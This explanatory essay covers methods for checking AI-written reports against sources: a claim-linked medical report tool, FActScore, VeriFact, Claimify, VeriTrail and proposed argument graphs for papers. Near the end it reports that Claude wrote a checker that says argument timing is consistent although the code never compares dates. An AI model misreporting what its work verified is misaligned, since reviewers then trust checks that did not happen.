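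The third product reads an injured worker's medical records and drafts an expert opinion, often fifty pages or longer, for a compensation claim. The doctor who signed it had to check every fact and inference against the records, which could take as long as writing the report. Husain advised the founder to show the evidence first. In the new sketch, the tool draws 24 findings from 18 records and links them to pages. One finding is a contradiction between the treating physician, who recorded a positive result on a test for nerve pain, and an earlier examiner, who recorded a negative one. The doctor checks the findings, resolves the contradictions and fills the gaps, and then the tool builds the report from what the doctor accepted.

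All three designs give the reader smaller things to check, which plausibly helps. But a busy doctor could click "include" 24 times without opening a page. Only a trial with planted errors would show how often that happens.

### A medical paragraph, claim by claim

A shortened version of the causation argument in Husain's original report might read:

> The patient hurt his back lifting a carton on 3 March 2025, and an MRI on 18 March showed a herniated disc. His chart contains no record of earlier back treatment. The accident therefore caused the herniation.

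Splitting the paragraph and looking for a source for each part gives four claims:

| Claim | Source | What the doctor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient hurt his back lifting a carton on 3 March | Intake form, p. 14 | That the form says so, and whether to believe the patient's own account |
| An MRI on 18 March showed a herniated disc | MRI report, p. 9 | The page |
| The chart contains no record of earlier back treatment | All 18 records | That the search missed nothing, since no single page can show this |
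| The accident caused the herniation | **No single source: inference** | Whether the other claims and the rest of the chart justify it |

The two linked pages also contain facts that the paragraph leaves out. The intake form mentions a back strain in 2019, and the MRI report describes older wear at a neighbouring disc. The claim about earlier treatment may still be true, because people can strain their backs without seeing a doctor. But most readers would conclude from it that the patient's back had been healthy. A better version would be:

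> The patient reports hurting his back lifting a carton on 3 March 2025 (p. 14), and an MRI on 18 March showed a herniated disc (p. 9). His chart contains no record of earlier back treatment, but it mentions a strain in 2019 (p. 14) and older wear at a neighbouring disc (p. 9). *Inference for the doctor to decide: the accident caused the herniation.*

The new paragraph is longer and less decisive. It also shows the doctor which sentence needs medical judgement and which facts bear on it.

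### Scoring a text fact by fact

A doctor can review 24 findings, but nobody can do this for thousands of AI-written texts a day. The standard automatic method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and compare each fact with a trusted source. The score is

number of supported facts / number of facts

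Min and colleagues used the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. They split sentences because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checkers gave the original ChatGPT a score of 58% and the search-based system Perplexity 71%. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4. An automatic version estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%, and the team used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

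The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself and that all facts matter equally. The last assumption is clearly false for a medical report, where the score would give a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong room number.

Min and colleagues also point out that the score measures precision and not recall, so a text with few claims can score well. But padding can also raise the score. If the source supports seven of a report's ten claims, the report scores 70%. Adding ten trivial claims that the source supports raises this to 17 out of 20, or 85%, although the three unsupported claims are still there. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this kind of inflation in VeriScore, a later method based on FActScore, which counted repeated claims, irrelevant claims and even bare song titles as supported.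 The choice of source also affected the results, since Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported.

### What a split can lose

Splitting text into simple claims can make uncheckable passages checkable. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, compared summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays with the patients' records. When they divided human-written summaries by sentence, 19.8% of the pieces weren't usable claims, often because they were fragments or too vague. When an LLM rewrote the same summaries as simple claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

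One of the LLM-written summaries stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The records showed that they had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly afterwards. VeriFact caught the error because the cause and the effect had stayed in one claim when the summary was split. Two separate claims, that the patient had septic shock and that doctors intubated him, would both have passed.

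VeriFact's verdicts agreed with the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. A consensus is easier to agree with than one person's verdict, so this doesn't quite mean that VeriFact is better than a clinician. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. For statements in LLM-written summaries that at least one clinician called unsupported, agreement among the clinicians fell to about a third. Some drop is inevitable, since this selection leaves out every statement that all of them accepted. Even so, people can disagree about the statements that a checker is supposed to catch.

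Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after a split. They found four kinds of error:

- The split leaves out a detail or a relationship, such as a cause or a contrast.
- A claim becomes ambiguous, for example because "his" no longer refers to anyone.
- The split produces too many claims, some of them repetitive.
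- A claim says something that the original text did not.

They also measured the overall effect using balanced accuracy, shown in the table. This averages a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Texts | Whole text | Split with FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Claims from Wikipedia | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | Claims from Wikipedia | 80.0% | 71.1% |
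| MiniCheck | ChatGPT's answers | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT's answers | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weakest checker slightly and harmed the ones that already did well. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A be the checker's accuracy on the whole text and e the chance that a search for evidence goes wrong. After a split, the accuracy on each simpler claim is A′, and E is the total error from the split and all the extra searches. Splitting helps when

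A′ × (1 − E) > A × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the overall result improves from 57% to about 64%. A strong checker's accuracy might rise only from 88% to 92%, and the overall result would then fall from about 84% to 78%.

The benefit of splitting also depends on the length of the text. When Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to the Wikipedia claims, splitting slightly improved MiniCheck's results instead of worsening them. In another test, splitting a text into more claims than it had sentences never gave the best result. Showing an LLM the errors in its own split and asking for a better one raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%.

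Other studies also found no ideal size for a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, reports no consistent gain from splitting claims, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) shows that the best size depends on the checker. Claims can also be too large. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), checkers sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

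*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved results only if each small claim came with its own evidence. Giving every small claim the same evidence as the original claim could make results worse. This supports linking to single pages, as Husain does, rather than listing 18 records at the end of a report. But most of these experiments measure automatic verdicts, and it is still unknown whether small claims help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

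### Sentences with more than one meaning

Some ambiguous sentences have no correct split into separate claims. For example, a report might say that AI has improved renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies improved in both areas, or that A improved in energy and B in agriculture. A splitter that picks one meaning may produce a claim the writer never made.

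Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a system called Claimify that can decline to choose. It works in three stages:

1. An LLM removes anything that nobody could verify, such as advice or opinion.
2. It looks for ambiguity and asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the surrounding text. If they wouldn't, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and doesn't split it.
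3. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

The brackets matter because a claim can look complete and still lack context. In another of their examples, John Smith expresses support for government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes them in healthcare and wrongly reject the claim.

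Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and found that 99.0% of its claims followed from the original text. VeriScore scored 99.2%, but it captured only 56% of the checkable information, while Claimify captured 88%. A splitter can avoid mistakes by leaving out much of what needs checking, so the share of claims that follow from the text is not enough to judge it by. Claimify was only slightly better at keeping context. By their measure, about 81% of its claims had enough context, compared with about 78% for the other methods.

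When Claimify declines to split an ambiguous sentence, it drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. A false statement can therefore go unchecked because it is in the same sentence as an ambiguous one. Someone who uses the system for an important report should send the dropped sentences back to the writer, or ask the LLM that wrote them for a clearer version.

### Finding the step that introduced an error

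Long reports often go through several drafts. An LLM may summarize a thousand articles, then summarize groups of those summaries, and finally write an answer, much as OpenAI's early system summarized novels. If the answer contains an unsupported claim, a reader can find it by comparing the answer with the articles, but won't learn which step to fix.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) solves this by keeping all the intermediate texts and recording which texts were used to produce each one. It traces a claim backwards from the final text. In each round, an LLM picks out sentences that support or contradict the claim and gives a verdict, and VeriTrail then moves on to the texts those sentences were based on. The LLM returns the sentence numbers and a summary, and a program looks up the sentences themselves, so the LLM can't invent a quotation.

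Suppose a report states that a company bought two startups in 2020. The section summary it draws on states the same, so the report's claim is marked "supported". But the articles behind that summary describe one purchase and one partnership, so the summary's claim is marked "not supported". The LLM must have made the mistake when it wrote the section summary.

The method also has to combine sources. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, the company bought the two startups "as part of its expansion into healthcare". One intermediate text mentions one purchase, another mentions the second, and a third describes the company's strategy for that year. The whole claim is supported only by the three texts together. A rule that every claim must have one source would reject it, but a list of all three links would let a reader judge whether the combined support is enough.

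The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. An important setting is the number of "not supported" verdicts in a row after which VeriTrail stops checking a claim. The table compares two values of this setting with a simpler method, which gives an LLM the 15 passages from the original documents that are most similar to the claim.

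| Method | Unsupported claims found (books) | Alarms that were right (books) | Unsupported claims found (news) | Alarms that were right (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, one failed round | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| VeriTrail, three failed rounds | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% |
| 15 similar passages | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |

Stopping after one failed round suits a hospital or a court, where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. With three rounds, VeriTrail finds about as many errors as the simpler method, with far fewer false alarms. Newer models would probably improve all these figures. VeriTrail mainly requires the workflow to save its intermediate texts, and one workflow in the study produced more than 100,000.

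### When every claim is true

A report can pass all these checks and still mislead, most simply by leaving something out. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a headline that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's electronic census. It was partly true, but it left out that the government would supply the gadgets, so people didn't have to buy them.

A summary can also mislead by changing the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she then goes out with John. If a summary says first that Amy went out with John, that seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

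The researchers made misleading versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes by changing the order of events, then tested whether automatic evaluators scored the faithful versions higher. FActScore's method did so 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini did so 64% of the time when it compared the whole summary with the source. A current model would probably do much better at reading the whole text. But a stronger model can't fix a method that checks each event separately, because both versions contain the same events. Zheng and colleagues improved on such methods by also checking the order of events against the source.

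A false inference from true facts is harder to catch, as with the claim that the accident caused the herniation. Inferences are easiest to check when they are arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against figures from companies' official filings. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. This result doesn't show how many true claims VeriFin rejects. VeriFin also checks only what a claim states, and a company can mislead investors with correct arithmetic, for example by comparing this quarter with an unusually bad one.

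FActScore and VeriTrail both start from the report and look for support in the sources. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the sources and ask what the report should have mentioned. Husain's medical tool does this by going through the chart before anyone writes a conclusion, which reveals the strain in 2019.

The tool can still overlook a fact, and the doctor won't see a finding that isn't there. One remedy is to read some randomly chosen pages in full. If 5% of the pages contain a relevant fact that the tool missed, reading 20 of them gives a

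1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of finding at least one. The doctor would then know not to rely on the list.

### Research papers as graphs of short arguments

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that a paper turns a network of claims and evidence into continuous prose, and that every reviewer has to reconstruct the network. This mattered less when the effort of writing a plausible paper discouraged bad ones. AI has made such papers easy to write but not comparably easy to check.

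Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* alongside each paper, a graph whose nodes are mostly claims, pieces of evidence and assumptions, with arrows showing which nodes support or contradict others. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to plan Lean proofs as graphs of lemmas. Lean checks whether a lemma is proved, whereas "supported" in a blueprint only means that the author considers the claim settled.

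Two kinds of node represent what a list of separate claims can't. A *synthesis* node represents an inference that needs several premises together. In the medical example, it would connect the injury, the MRI and the missing treatment records to the conclusion about the cause. A *risk* node attaches an objection to a particular claim. A reviewer who knew about the strain in 2019 could attach it as an objection to the conclusion about the cause, and the author would have to answer it or stop calling the conclusion supported.

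Ma's prototype also runs about a dozen automatic checks on the graph. For example, it warns about unsupported claims and claims that support each other in a circle. It can't check whether a piece of evidence really supports a claim.

A legal example shows how little such structural checks can establish. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude turn 164 pages of briefs from a US Supreme Court case into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 arrows marking attacks and 40 marking support. Claude also wrote a program to check the graph. The program confirms that every arrow connects two existing arguments, which is useful, but an arrow can still connect the wrong ones. It also reports that the timing of the arguments is consistent, although the code printed in the paper never compares dates. Claude wrote that an expert would have to confirm the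 legal accuracy.

Authors would need time to make blueprints, and dividing an argument well takes expert judgement. An author can hide the weakest step inside one large node, on purpose or by accident. Someone who fakes a paper with AI can fake its graph too, though Ma expects some inconsistencies to become easier to spot. Journals might demand graphs from authors without reducing reviewers' work, and some research, such as interpretive or ethnographic work, may not fit the format.

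Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many people check the paper. If a graph takes an author ten extra hours and saves each careful reader half an hour, 20 such readers together save as much time as the author spent. Three or four reviewers would be too few to justify the work, but a paper that many others build on could have enough readers. Having an AI system draft the graph would reduce the author's work, but the author would still need to check the draft.

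These figures are illustrative, because nobody has yet measured the cost or the saving. Ma offers a working prototype and part of the proposal's own argument in graph form, and describes the benefit to reviewers as a hypothesis. Ma suggests several studies, including one that compares how many errors reviewers find in a paper and in its blueprint. Some of those errors, such as a missing risk or an unjustified synthesis, should leave every individual claim true, because claim-by-claim checking misses errors of this kind.
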